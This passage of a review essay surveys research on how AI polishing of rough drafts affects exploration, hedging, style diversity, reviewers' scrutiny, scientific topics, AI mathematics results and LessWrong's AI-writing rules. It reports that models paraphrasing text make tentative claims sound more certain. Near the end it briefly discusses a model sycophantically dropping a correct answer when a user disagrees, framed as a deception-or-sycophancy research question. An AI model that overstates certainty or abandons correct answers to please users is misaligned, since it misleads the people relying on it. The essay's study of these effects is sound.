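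Polyak and Balkhyoor accept the obvious objection that writers often discover what they think by putting it into words. They also grant that prompting helps people who already have a direction in mind. Their argument is weaker still for written drafts, because someone with a rough note has already put the idea into words and can paste the note in unchanged. But they add that a language tool would have to support fragments, hesitation and contradiction "without immediately optimizing toward polished output". An assistant that cleans up every note polishes it immediately, so it could close off an idea that the prompt had left open.

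### When the AI develops a person's own idea

One experiment comes much closer to polishing because the AI worked on what people had written themselves. In *Agency Configurations in Generative AI Ideation*, 276 people each typed an idea for improving journeys on crowded trains. For some, an AI turned the idea into either a fuller description or a picture. A comparison group was instead told to imagine their idea in use. Everyone could then revise their idea as often as they liked.

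Ideas revised with AI text scored 18% higher for creativity than those revised with AI pictures, and 30% higher than those of people who worked without AI. People who received text put in about as much effort as those without AI, while people who received pictures put in 24% less, measured by keystrokes and time.

The results also depended on how developed the idea was. Pictures made very vague ideas more creative without extra effort, while text had the advantage once an idea was more specific. The paper attributes this to how much detail each format requires. An image generator must choose shapes, colours and a setting even if the person has not thought about them, which makes the idea look complete, while a description can leave them for the person to work out. When an idea is very vague, the invented details may give the person a place to start.

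This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry about polishing, because having an AI fill out a rough idea did not stop people from improving it. Even a finished-looking picture seems to have helped when the idea was at its vaguest. But software calculated the creativity score as the average of novelty and usefulness, and usefulness included how clear and well written the description was, so someone who copied the AI's sentences could have gained points without having a better idea.

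More importantly for exploration, the platform asked each person for one idea and encouraged them to refine it. The researchers did not count how many people thought of a different idea or wanted to start again. For the sleep researcher, the equivalent would be a better account of how napping affects memory, with no way to tell whether she would otherwise have gone back to coffee.

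## Experiments on AI editing of text, from the writer's and the reader's side

Experiments on AI editing address the question most directly, because the AI works on text that a person has already written. Most compare the text before and after editing. Whether the changes could keep anyone from discovering something depends partly on what writers gain from finding their own words, which psychologists were studying long before language models existed.

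### What writers learn by drafting

Linda Flower and John Hayes divided writing into separate mental processes. As *Reactive Writers* (2026) summarises their model, a proposer generates ideas, a translator puts them into language, a transcriber produces the text and an evaluator assesses it. In theories of this kind, writers make discoveries by solving problems. The sleep researcher, for example, realises that a reader won't know what "worse" means, tries to define it, and finds she has to look at her data again.

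Galbraith and Baaijen (2018), in *The Work of Writing*, think that writing involves two processes. In one, writers deliberately retrieve what they know and rearrange it to suit their goals for the text. In the other, they develop their understanding as they produce sentences, following an organisation they could not have stated in advance. Good writing needs both, but they conflict because a text for readers needs an explicit organisation, while the writer's understanding develops through an implicit one.

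The two theories imply different effects of AI on writers. If discovery is all deliberate problem solving, wording sentences competes with it for attention. In 1988 the psychologist Ronald Kellogg presented evidence that people write better texts after making an outline, apparently because it separates working out ideas from writing good prose. An assistant that takes over the prose should then help the writer think. But if Galbraith and Baaijen are right, the writer loses a source of ideas when she stops producing sentences. A page with a thesis and headings would also impose an explicit organisation before she had got very far by following the implicit one.

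Baaijen, Galbraith and de Glopper (2014) tested the two-process theory on 84 university students who planned their texts in different ways, and the results supported it. How well outlining worked depended on the students' beliefs about writing, which reflected whether they preferred to start from a plan or from the text itself. Those beliefs also affected how far their understanding developed as they wrote. Early polishing might therefore harm people who find their argument while typing more than people who have worked it out beforehand. The study did not assign these beliefs, though, so students with different beliefs may have differed in other ways too.

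It is also hard to show that writing itself produces the discoveries. *Cognitive Processes in Writing-to-Learn* (Peters, 2025) defines the claim as one about writing specifically, as opposed to thinking or speaking. If the sleep researcher would have discovered as much by talking to a colleague for twenty minutes, she can have that conversation and let an assistant write her page.

Some evidence suggests that fluent text discourages people from rewriting. Zhou and Sterman (2024), in *Ai.llude*, gave 27 creative writers a text editor with two kinds of AI suggestion. One was a fluent continuation of the story. The other ran together four unrelated fragments, such as a plot event and a detail of the setting, so that writers could not use it unchanged. Writers kept less of the fragments and rewrote them more. They also used the fragments to think of ideas, even when they kept none of the AI's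 words, while the fluent continuations mainly made writing easier. Fluency may not fully explain these differences, because the fragments also offered four ideas at once, and writers had to rewrite them just to make them grammatical.

### How much an edit changes

Early drafts are full of words like "seem", "mostly" and "perhaps", which mark what the author has not settled. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested whether models preserve this uncertainty. Five models paraphrased 397 single-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Another model then compared each paraphrase with its original, without labels showing which was which, and judged which sounded more certain. In one example, a radiologist listed lung disease among the possible explanations for a feature of a chest X-ray, and a model's paraphrase gave it as the cause.

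Paraphrasing changed the apparent certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the scientific findings, depending on the model. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Four of the five models made tentative findings sound more certain in 50% to 75% of cases, across paraphrases and newspaper-style rewrites combined. Rough notes would usually be tentative too.

Some of these changes may be errors by the judge. People agree only weakly about which of two sentences sounds more certain, although the judge matched the average human opinion better than a typical person did. But random errors should produce about as many apparent decreases as increases, so they do not explain why increases were more common.

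Belem and colleagues found that instructing models to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the original certainty helped only partly. The share of paraphrases that changed the certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%, and increases became about as common as decreases. That would remove the bias across a large collection of edited texts, but many of an individual author's claims would still shift. Larger models were not consistently better. Repeated paraphrasing made the radiology reports less faithful to the original certainty, with one model having raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. In the scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round.

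*SciZoom* (2026) found a similar trend in published machine learning abstracts, where words such as "may", "might" and "suggest" became 22.8% less frequent after language models came into use. AI editing could have caused this, but researchers may also have become bolder for other reasons.

AI edits can remove signs of reasoning as well as signs of doubt. In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) had three models from competing companies rewrite 300 personal stories. Words such as "because" and "therefore" became rarer, while abstract nouns such as "situation" and "realization" became more common. Causal words became rarer even when the models were told to preserve the author's voice. An author who reads her own "because" can ask whether it is true, which she can't do with a noun like "situation". But an edit can remove a causal word and keep the reason, as when "I left because I was tired"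 becomes "Tired, I left".

Researchers disagree about how much of a text's overall meaning survives AI editing. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had three older models polish thousands of texts and concluded that the core content remained. 87% of the polished texts scored above 0.95 for similarity to their originals, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. That seems to conflict with the large shifts in meaning that Abdulhai and colleagues found in edited student essays.

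The studies used different models and instructions, but their results probably also disagree because they measured meaning differently. A similarity score for a whole text may barely change when an edit reverses one claim or removes a crucial "perhaps". The scores also reflect style, and even when Abdulhai and colleagues asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%. Belem and colleagues compared single claims, so their results are better evidence of what an author would lose.

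The models in the essay study also received an expert's comments on each essay, including comments on its content, even when the instruction was to correct only the grammar. The models changed the essays even more without the comments, which suggests that the comments were not why they went beyond correcting grammar.

### Can any rewording be lossless?

Sophie Alpert, who wrote a policy on how engineers may use AI in their writing, argues that "every rewrite and rephrase changes the meaning of your writing" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *There are no lossless transformations of natural-language text*). She adds that information will be lost if the rewriter has a less detailed idea of what the author meant than the author does.

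The argument depends mainly on the second step. An author who rewrites her own note also changes its meaning, but she can tell which changes she wants. An assistant has only the note, which doesn't show whether the sleep researcher mentioned the Tuesday group in passing or because something about Tuesdays had been bothering her.

Alpert's policy requires authors to stand behind every sentence they share, which should catch many of the losses in a finished document. This safeguard is weaker for an early draft. If the sleep researcher hasn't yet decided what she meant by "worse", she can't check whether "impairs memory" means the same thing.

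How much information polishing removes depends on the kind of information and how heavily the assistant edits. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, had four small models polish everyday messages, then tested whether software trained on human judgements could still identify the messages' topics and how hostile or polite their writers were. For every tenth of the words a model changed, the software's ability to rank messages by hostility fell by about 10% and its ability to rank them by politeness by 8%, but its ability to identify the topic fell by under 1%. The model that changed only 10% of the words kept nearly all of the information.

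When Chen and Chen retrained the software on polished messages, it recovered only 39% of what it had lost about hostility, because polishing had made mild and hostile messages almost the same text. They did not test doubt, but if polishing affects it the same way, a colleague who reads a polished note could know exactly what it was about and be unable to tell which parts the author was unsure of.

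People writing in a second language can reasonably reply to Alpert that their first English draft has already lost information, because they wrote what they knew how to say. An edit that brings the text closer to what they meant may restore more than it removes. In July 2026, Moritz Angermann objected on a mailing list for the Haskell programming language that a draft policy on language models ignored such writers. He said he would be very happy for contributors to use these tools to make their documentation clearer and more idiomatic. Wolfgang (2026) replied that people who delegate this work don't train themselves to write better.

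Both could be right, since Angermann meant the document and Wolfgang meant the writer's skills. In practice, it is hard to get the help without the extra changes. According to *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026), language models asked to correct learners' grammar routinely over-correct, mixing necessary fixes with optional changes for fluency. That paper also used a specialised system that makes only minimal corrections, which would suit an early draft better. A writer could also keep her rough notes in her first language and have them translated once she knows what she thinks.

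### Do edited texts grow alike?

There is fairly strong evidence that AI polishing makes writing styles more alike. Sourati and colleagues had models polish 1,000 Reddit posts and 1,000 computer science papers from before ChatGPT's release. The variance in writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%. Van Nuenen measured 13 features of style and found that all three models shifted each one in the same direction, so authors would not avoid the effect by choosing different assistants. In a further test, a program used style alone to match each rewritten story to one of the 300 originals. It chose correctly 14.3% of the time for one model and under 2% for the other two.

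*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reaches the milder conclusion stated in its title. Edited texts did share some habits, and "notably" was 27 times as common in them as in human writing. But texts can become more alike without sharing one recognisable style, especially if the editing is light.

It is hard for writers to restore their own style afterwards. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people revised AI-generated text to match their own style. The revised texts were still more alike than the same people's unaided writing, and each was closer in style to other people's revised texts than to the reviser's own unaided writing. They started from the AI's text, so they had more to undo than someone whose own draft AI had polished.

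None of this shows that the ideas converge, but *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether they do. One model revised 1,375 student essays about car-free cities or the US electoral college, following three different instructions. A second model scored every essay on several aspects of its argument. The table shows how much the variance of these scores changed from the original essays.

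| Aspect of the essay | "Please improve" | Strengthen the argument and add counterarguments | Rewrite in your own way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical connections | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Departure from standard structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Number and integration of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between abstract and concrete | +36% | +41% | +31% |

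The first row is mostly good news for the students. With the simplest instruction, coherence rose from 2.1 to 4.1 out of 5 in the least coherent third of essays and from 3.5 to 4.1 in the most coherent third, so the essays became more similar because the weak ones improved. The row on structure is more worrying because the 34 most unusual essays became more conventional, falling from 2.9 to 2.1.

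Inoshita and colleagues interpret the increases as diversification, but the variance of a score is a poor measure of how diverse a pool of essays is. Two essays can both score 3 for viewpoints and present different ones. If the model added the same counterargument to half of the essays, the scores would spread out while the arguments became more alike. The study does show that the wording of the request matters, since a vague request and a specific one had opposite effects on how much depth of argument varied.

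### AI before or after a person's own ideas

In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the timing of AI help. They asked 60 people to think of arguments for a health claim, for example that excessive daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain conditions. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, while the other half had to write at least three ideas of their own first.

| Measure | AI from the start | AI after own ideas | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
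|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments per person | 3.9 | 5.6 | 6.3% |
| Similarity to the AI's ideas | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.6% |
| Time taken | 9.6 minutes | 11.9 minutes | not reported |

The difference in similarity, which is the clearest result, is partly due to the design. People who must write three ideas before seeing the AI's will submit some ideas that the AI did not supply, unless they delete them. They also worked 24% longer, which may explain some of their extra arguments. The variety of each person's ideas did not differ significantly between the groups.

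People who started with AI rated their own creativity lower after the task than before it, while the ratings of those who started alone hardly changed. One participant who had AI from the start said it "devalues the time that goes into my own thought process". Someone who feels this way may stop looking for ideas sooner, though the experiment did not follow people into a later task.

Qin and colleagues studied AI as a source of ideas. Polishing always comes after a person has written something herself, so someone who has her note polished is more like the group that started alone. The sleep researcher, for example, had written down three explanations before she asked for help. The experiment suggests that people mostly keep the ideas they have already written down when they start using AI. But the AI in the experiment added suggestions and left people's own ideas where they were, whereas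 the sleep researcher's AI moved her point about coffee to "Limitations".

How people use the AI probably matters as well as when they use it. In another part of their study, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a model however they liked. About half of the 55 used it lightly, for information or advice, or refused to let it write anything. Their essays varied about as much as those of people without AI. Neutral essays were 69% more common among those who had the model write much of the text than among people without AI.

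Since people chose how to use the model, those with no firm opinion may have left more of the writing to it. The heavy users also said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were as satisfied with them as everyone else was with theirs. If that is typical, dissatisfaction with the results is unlikely to make people stop relying heavily on models.

### A proposal with two planted flaws

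A polished draft also affects the people who read it. Atlassian, which makes software for teams, asked 903 office workers to review a colleague's proposal to reduce requests to an IT help desk. The proposal had two serious flaws. It called for a self-help website but included no plan for getting employees to use it, and it measured success by website visits instead of the number of requests.

Each reviewer saw one of three versions: a rough one, an AI-polished one, or the polished one marked "Status: Early Draft" with a request for feedback. The AI corrected grammar, added formatting and replaced plain words with business language, but left both flaws in the text.

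Reviewers who saw the unlabelled polished version were 22% less likely to flag the first flaw than those who saw the rough version, and 15% less likely to flag the second. They were also 18% less willing to give feedback, 1.7 times as likely to think the author had put in a lot of effort, and 2.5 times as likely to see the draft as close to final.

These reviewers spent 62% more time on the proposal, so they did not miss the flaws by skimming. Atlassian also says that they read it 31% more slowly. Together, the two figures suggest that the polished version was roughly 12% to 24% longer, depending on how Atlassian calculated reading speed. So the reviewers may have missed more because they had more business language to get through, rather than because the draft looked finished.

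The results with the label are some evidence against that explanation. The text was the same, but reviewers were as willing to criticise the labelled draft as the rough version, and the share who saw the draft as close to final fell from 37% to 21%. Atlassian says that the label almost entirely removed the effect of polish. The author also did not lose credit, as 69% of reviewers thought the labelled draft had taken a lot of effort, compared with 64% without the label.

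However, the label always came with the request for feedback, which might make people try harder with any document. Atlassian did not test the two separately, or add them to the rough version. An author can easily use both, so this matters more for understanding the effect than for deciding what to do.

Atlassian describes the drops as significant but gives only relative changes, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If half of the reviewers had flagged each flaw in the rough version, polish would have lowered the shares to 39% and 42.5%. With about 300 people per version, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the smaller one about 6% of the time. The same relative drop would be more convincing if the starting rate were higher.

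A language model also coded the reviewers' open-ended answers. If people criticise a polished document more gently, the model may have missed some of their criticisms, which would exaggerate the effect. All the results come from one proposal, and the reviewers did not have to face its supposed author afterwards.

Younger and more junior reviewers accounted for most of the effect. Polish made people under 30 and entry-level employees much worse at finding the flaws, but made no meaningful difference to people over 45 or to managers. Atlassian attributes this to the older employees' and managers' experience. But older employees are more often managers, so the two groups may be largely the same people, and an effect is harder to detect in a small part of the sample. If the pattern holds, the sleep researcher should show her polished draft to her supervisor before other students.

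The first flaw resembles what early polishing might hide, because reviewers had to notice that something was missing. A colleague who reads that napping impairs memory would also have to notice that nobody had ruled out coffee. But Atlassian did not ask reviewers to suggest alternatives, so the experiment doesn't show whether polish makes people suggest fewer.

It is also only weak evidence about how authors read their own drafts. An author already knows that her draft is early, whereas the reviewers learned this from the label. If the label works by giving people that information, authors should be less affected than reviewers, at least until they return to the draft a month later and have forgotten how little work was behind it.

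### Well-drawn ideas look more creative

Polished presentation can also improve people's opinion of an idea. Kudrowitz, Te and Wallace (2012), in *The influence of sketch quality on perception of product-idea creativity*, had four people with different drawing skills each sketch the same four ideas for a toaster. 360 reviewers ranked the ideas for creativity, each seeing one sketch of each idea. An idea was 2.3 times as likely to come first when reviewers saw its best-quality sketch. Each idea was drawn at every level of quality, so the difference must come from the drawing.

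The two studies concern different decisions, so this finding is compatible with Atlassian's advice to send a rough version when one wants criticism. A rough draft helps an author find out what is wrong with one idea, but rough ideas are at a disadvantage when people choose between several. If the sleep researcher shows her supervisor a clean page about naps and a scribbled line about coffee, the supervisor may prefer naps just because that idea is better presented.

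Kudrowitz and colleagues measured rankings, so the advantage came from looking better than the other sketches in the set. It should largely disappear if all the ideas are equally polished. The sleep researcher could leave all three of her explanations rough, or ask the assistant for three equally clean pages, which would take only a few more seconds.

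## Publication records and AI results in science and mathematics

Presentation may also sway journal reviewers, and many scientists now write papers with language models. Publication records cover millions of these papers, but they include only finished work, so they miss any idea lost between the first notes and the manuscript.

### Polished prose as a sign of good work

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the two versions to identify AI wording. They then looked for that wording in later abstracts and counted authors as adopters from their first paper that showed it. The method therefore detects something close to polishing, though at the end of a project.

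After adopting AI, authors posted more papers than similar authors who had not. The increase was 36% in the repository for physics, mathematics and computer science, 53% in biology and 60% in the social sciences. The increase was larger for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions (43% to 89%) than for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries (24% to 46%). This fits Fourie's point that polishing helps most when writing in English is slow.

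The true effect may be smaller. Authors can become adopters in this study only by posting a paper, so their adoption will often fall in a productive period. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. More papers also don't necessarily mean more exploration, since an author who posts three papers instead of two may have tried a new idea or just divided up an old one.

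They also tested whether sophisticated prose still indicates good research. They scored each abstract for complexity, based on sentence and word length, and checked whether the paper had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex prose went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference followed the same pattern.

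Complexity is only one part of polish, and a good edit often reduces it. The method also misses authors who heavily edit the model's output, so the AI-assisted group may contain a disproportionate number of careless authors. Still, reviewers can no longer treat sophisticated prose as a sign of care. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that reviewers will rely more on an author's reputation and institution, which would make it harder for unknown researchers to get unusual ideas considered.

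The same study's findings on what scientists read are more encouraging. In February 2023 Microsoft added an AI chat tool to its search engine, Bing. Afterwards, people who came to the physics and mathematics repository from Bing opened books 26% more often, relative to people who came from Google. They also opened newer and less-cited papers. The works in adopters' reference lists changed slightly in the same direction, becoming about four and a half months newer and 2% less cited. Some of the change at Bing may have occurred because the chat tool attracted new kinds of users. But none of these results suggest that AI led scientists back to the same famous papers.

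### Narrower topics among papers that use AI

A larger study of a different kind of AI reached a more worrying conclusion. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model on titles and abstracts from AI journals and conferences, then used it to find the papers that applied AI methods. The model scored 0.875 for agreement with experts' labels, where 1 is perfect. It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total.

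Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received almost five times as many citations. The expected time for a junior scientist to become a research project leader was 7.3 years for those who used AI and 8.7 years for those who did not.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues turned each paper into a list of numbers, as the studies of AI ideas did. They then drew batches of AI papers and of other papers and measured how wide an area each batch covered. The AI batches covered a 4.63% smaller area at the median. The gap appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

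The 4.63% is a difference between two sets of papers, although Hao and colleagues describe it as AI shrinking the range of topics that scientists study. AI papers make up less than 1% of the total, so they cannot have narrowed science as a whole by anything like that amount. They could even have broadened it, if they were added to the papers that would have been written anyway.

Some of the narrowness may also come from the study's method. In a discussion on the newsletter Programmable Mutter, a Google DeepMind employee pointed out that a program trained to recognise AI papers will pick ones that share technical vocabulary, which puts them closer together. Papers that all used electron microscopes might look narrow for the same reason. Another commenter objected that the study's definition of AI includes decades-old statistical techniques. Principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising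 data, is indeed among the most common methods in the AI papers.

Hao and colleagues' explanation is that AI is most useful where data are plentiful, so it draws scientists towards those subjects. They found that data availability was a major factor in where scientists used AI, while a subject's popularity and funding priority had almost no relation to AI use. The explanation is plausible, but it has little to do with polishing drafts. Most of the evidence predates ChatGPT, and the results for later years are preliminary.

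The career advantages are even harder to attribute to AI, because scientists who adopt it may also have more money, more programming skill or more ambitious collaborators. Hao and colleagues compared scientists whose early careers looked similar, and the advantages remained, but publication records don't show who had access to a good programmer.

Prolific scientists are also more likely to count as AI users. Suppose AI had no effect on how much scientists publish, and every paper had the same 0.75% chance of being an AI paper. Someone with 30 papers would have about a 20% chance of having at least one AI paper, and someone with three papers about a 2% chance. AI users would still have published more on average.

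Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another than papers citing the same non-AI paper. They interpret this as "lonely crowds" gathering around popular topics without much exchange. But the papers citing an AI paper also covered a 3.46% wider range of topics. The DeepMind employee suggested that AI papers often supply tools that many fields can use. That would explain both results, since a geologist and a cancer researcher who use the same tool have little reason to cite each other.

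### Monoculture and the case of AlphaFold

A 2026 article in *Communications Psychology* argues that AI is producing a scientific monoculture, a term borrowed from farms that grow a single crop. O'Brien and colleagues' simulations showed how this could happen when everyone takes the same advice. The DeepMind employee's main counterexample to such claims was AlphaFold, his company's AI system for predicting proteins' three-dimensional shapes. Determining one protein's shape by experiment can take years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021, researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted shapes almost overnight.

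According to Google DeepMind (2025), researchers who use AlphaFold 2 submit over 40% more novel experimental structures, and these are more likely to differ from known ones. The figures come from the Innovation Growth Lab, which took funding from DeepMind but kept control of the analysis. Like Hao and colleagues' career figures, they show an association that AI may not have caused, because the most adventurous laboratories may have been the quickest to adopt AlphaFold.

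Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, make a better comparison, between proteins that already had an experimental structure (only 8% of those studied) and proteins that did not. AlphaFold gave researchers little new information about the first group and a great deal about the second. After its release, basic research on the proteins without a structure rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on the others. Early drug development showed no such shift.

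*How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) found almost the opposite when it counted experimental structures. For proteins that AlphaFold could predict fully, the number of new structures rose by 41%, and further structures of already-solved proteins rose by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase, and most were of close relatives of solved proteins. Structures with novel folds became less common.

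Both results can be right because the studies count different things. A biologist with a good predicted shape for an obscure protein can go straight to studying its function. Hill and Stein would count the resulting paper as research on a less-studied protein, while Mohnen and Gans would count no new structure. AlphaFold may therefore have widened research on what proteins do while narrowing the experimental record of their shapes. Mohnen and Gans point out that later AI systems are trained on this record, so solving unfamiliar shapes has benefits for science that the laboratory may not receive.

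AlphaFold's predictions had passed demanding tests of accuracy, unlike the sleep researcher's polished note, which only appears to answer its question. A biologist using them therefore had good reason to move on to the next question.

### Exploration before a hot streak

If exploration matters, it should be visible in the careers of people who do outstanding work. In *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (2021), Lu Liu and colleagues studied hot streaks, periods in which someone produces several of their most successful works close together. Artists, film directors and scientists tended to work in varied styles or on varied topics before a hot streak, then to focus once it began. Hot streaks were associated with exploration followed by focus, but not with either alone.

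This matches the ten-hour example, in which the best plan was to collect many rough ideas and polish only one. But a correlation across careers cannot show that exploring caused the success. A scientist whose paper does well has good reason to write another on the same topic, so success could cause the focus. A secure job may also make it easier both to explore different topics and to do excellent work.

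The study also concerns exploration over years rather than hours. The varied early works were finished paintings, films and papers, so these people had explored by completing things. This offers some reassurance that polishing a work doesn't in itself prevent exploration, as long as the person then moves on to something different. The study doesn't show how many ideas each person dropped before finishing a work.

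### Mathematics speeds up

The view that discovery depends on people exploring for themselves is hardest to defend in recent mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal models.

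In many cases, people did little of the searching. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and that each result took an average of three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing.

Counterexamples, which can be found by checking many cases, made up 21% of OpenAI's results, so the AI did not succeed just by searching for them. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

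Some of the proofs also connected distant parts of mathematics. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes a reaction from Roman Sauer, who had developed a trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from another field, ergodic theory. He found that the AI had used the trick where he had not, in "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that he considers as far apart as possible.

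So discovery can speed up while people explore less, at least when the problem is already stated. An open problem in mathematics specifies what would count as an answer, and software can check a proof step by step. Of OpenAI's 372 results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language built for such checking. If the AI commits too early to a bad approach, the proof fails, however well it reads. But no program can tell the sleep researcher whether coffee is the cause. AI systems now also do alignment research, where success is often harder to check than a proof.

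### Finding new questions

None of these counts measures whether mathematicians are finding new questions. A ranking by mentions favours problems people have discussed for years, so even a good question first asked this autumn could hardly appear in it. OpenAI's model also worked on problems it was given.

Many mathematicians think the questions matter more than the answers. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration describing solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, published it on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. A solution used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them. The signatories fear that rapid true-or-false verdicts from AI will break this connection.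 They also say that years of training have taught people to form new questions as well as produce results, and that AI can now supply many of the results without the training.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, are harsher, arguing that a proof becomes shared knowledge only after people have read, criticised and generalised it, and that hundreds of dense manuscripts will exhaust the attention this requires. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, is much more enthusiastic about the results, but he too thinks their further use depends on somebody understanding them. He has no doubt that mathematicians could do "all sorts of new things" with the ideas in all 372 if they absorbed them. The disagreement is largely about whether people will do that reading or AI will take it over as well.

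A published answer can also discourage people from developing it. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) recalls announcing what he considers his best theorem in a remark at the bottom of his last conference slide. He hoped a younger mathematician would write it up as part of a broader theory, but later concluded that by claiming the result he had removed anyone's incentive to do so. The remark was hardly polished, so the problem was who would get the credit. Hundreds of AI proofs could have the same effect on a much larger scale, unless mathematicians start to reward explanation more than priority.

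These are arguments and anecdotes, and nobody has yet counted the new questions that came out of the AI results. Auffinger (2026), in *Open problems, open mathematics*, suggests that mathematicians look at neighbouring fields such as biology. The closest precedent there is AlphaFold, which largely answered a famous question. Researchers then asked more about what obscure proteins do, but they were choosing among questions that biologists already knew how to ask about any protein, which is easier than inventing a new kind of question.

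For mathematics, the evidence would have to come from papers that build on AI proofs. If those papers introduce as many new concepts and conjectures as papers building on comparable human proofs, the medallists' fear will look exaggerated. OpenAI's October results are only two months old, so it is too early to tell.

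## Alignment research: arguments, site rules and tests of AI researchers

Finding new questions matters a great deal in AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Some of its problems are easy to state, such as making a model refuse harmful requests more often. Others lack agreed concepts. For example, to tell whether a model is deceiving someone, researchers have to attribute beliefs and intentions to it, which *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) describes as difficult. Other work concerns future systems that nobody can examine yet. A draft about such a problem may be vague because the problem is vague, even if the author has thought about it carefully.

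Suppose an alignment researcher sees a model give a correct answer and drop it when the user disagrees. She notes that it "seems to know better but goes along", and wonders whether this is lying, politeness, or a sign that the model never had a view of its own. If she asks an AI assistant for a clean version of the note, the assistant has to name the behaviour. It might choose "deception" and write about models that say what they believe to be false, or choose "sycophancy" and write about models that tell users what they want to hear. Either version would be sensible, but it could lose the question of whether the model had a view at all, which may be the best thing in the note.

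### What clear writing used to show

Justis Mills edits drafts for LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. In *Don't Let LLMs Write For You* (2026), Mills argues that clear human writing is evidence of clear thinking. When people write about an idea they don't understand, their writing stays muddled until they work the idea out. A language model can write clearly about an idea that nobody has worked out, so the clarity of its prose is much weaker evidence of clear thinking.

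Asking the model for criticism may not help either. If the argument is muddled enough, Mills says, the model generates more or less random objections and the author adds a caveat for each. The resulting draft has sources and caveats but no careful thought behind them. This limits the earlier advice to use AI as a critic, because a rough alignment note may not yet contain a claim definite enough to criticise.

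Mills also describes revising the abstract of an academic paper. Claude's version looked good, but Mills wrote a new one from scratch and only then noticed that Claude's included unnecessary points and stressed unimportant ones. This resembles Wang's constructed case, in which acceptable text removes the author's reason to look again. But Mills had only skimmed Claude's version, so a careful reading might have revealed the same problems. An abstract also comes at the end of a project, when most of the exploring is over.

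One commenter objected that Mills's low opinion of AI prose may be self-confirming, because readers recognise the bad examples and mistake the good ones for human writing. Mills replied that much bad AI writing comes from people who don't think there is a problem. Advising them to avoid writing with AI unless they are good at it would achieve nothing, Mills argued, because they already think they are good at it.

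Blind reviews offer better evidence that good presentation can hide a weak idea. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals in four areas, using only literature available by 2025, and compared them with papers that the same research communities published in 2026. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers on presentation and furthest behind on expected success. A reader who chose what to pursue by its presentation would therefore have overrated the AI's ideas.

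The AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst. This is evidence against the idea that these models were finding good directions people had overlooked, although experts can also undervalue unfamiliar ideas. The study covers AI research in general, but the problem may be worse in alignment, where a bad idea can last longer without a decisive test. Polish can also discourage the scrutiny that would expose a bad idea, as it did when office workers reviewed a flawed proposal.

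### LessWrong's rules

In March 2025, LessWrong allowed established users to write with AI if they added significant value, vouched for everything in the text and avoided the typical style of an AI assistant. As a rough guideline, they were to spend at least one minute per 50 words. First-time authors could not use AI text. That spring, moderators said they were getting four or five AI-written submissions a day.

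LessWrong's moderators revised the policy in March 2026. They admitted that the rule about style had amounted to a ban on AI writing, which they had enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on established ones. The site now lets authors include AI text in a block labelled with the model's name. Authors must label text that a model wrote, even if a person revised it, and text that a person wrote but a model substantially revised. Software rejects posts that look too much like unlabelled AI writing.

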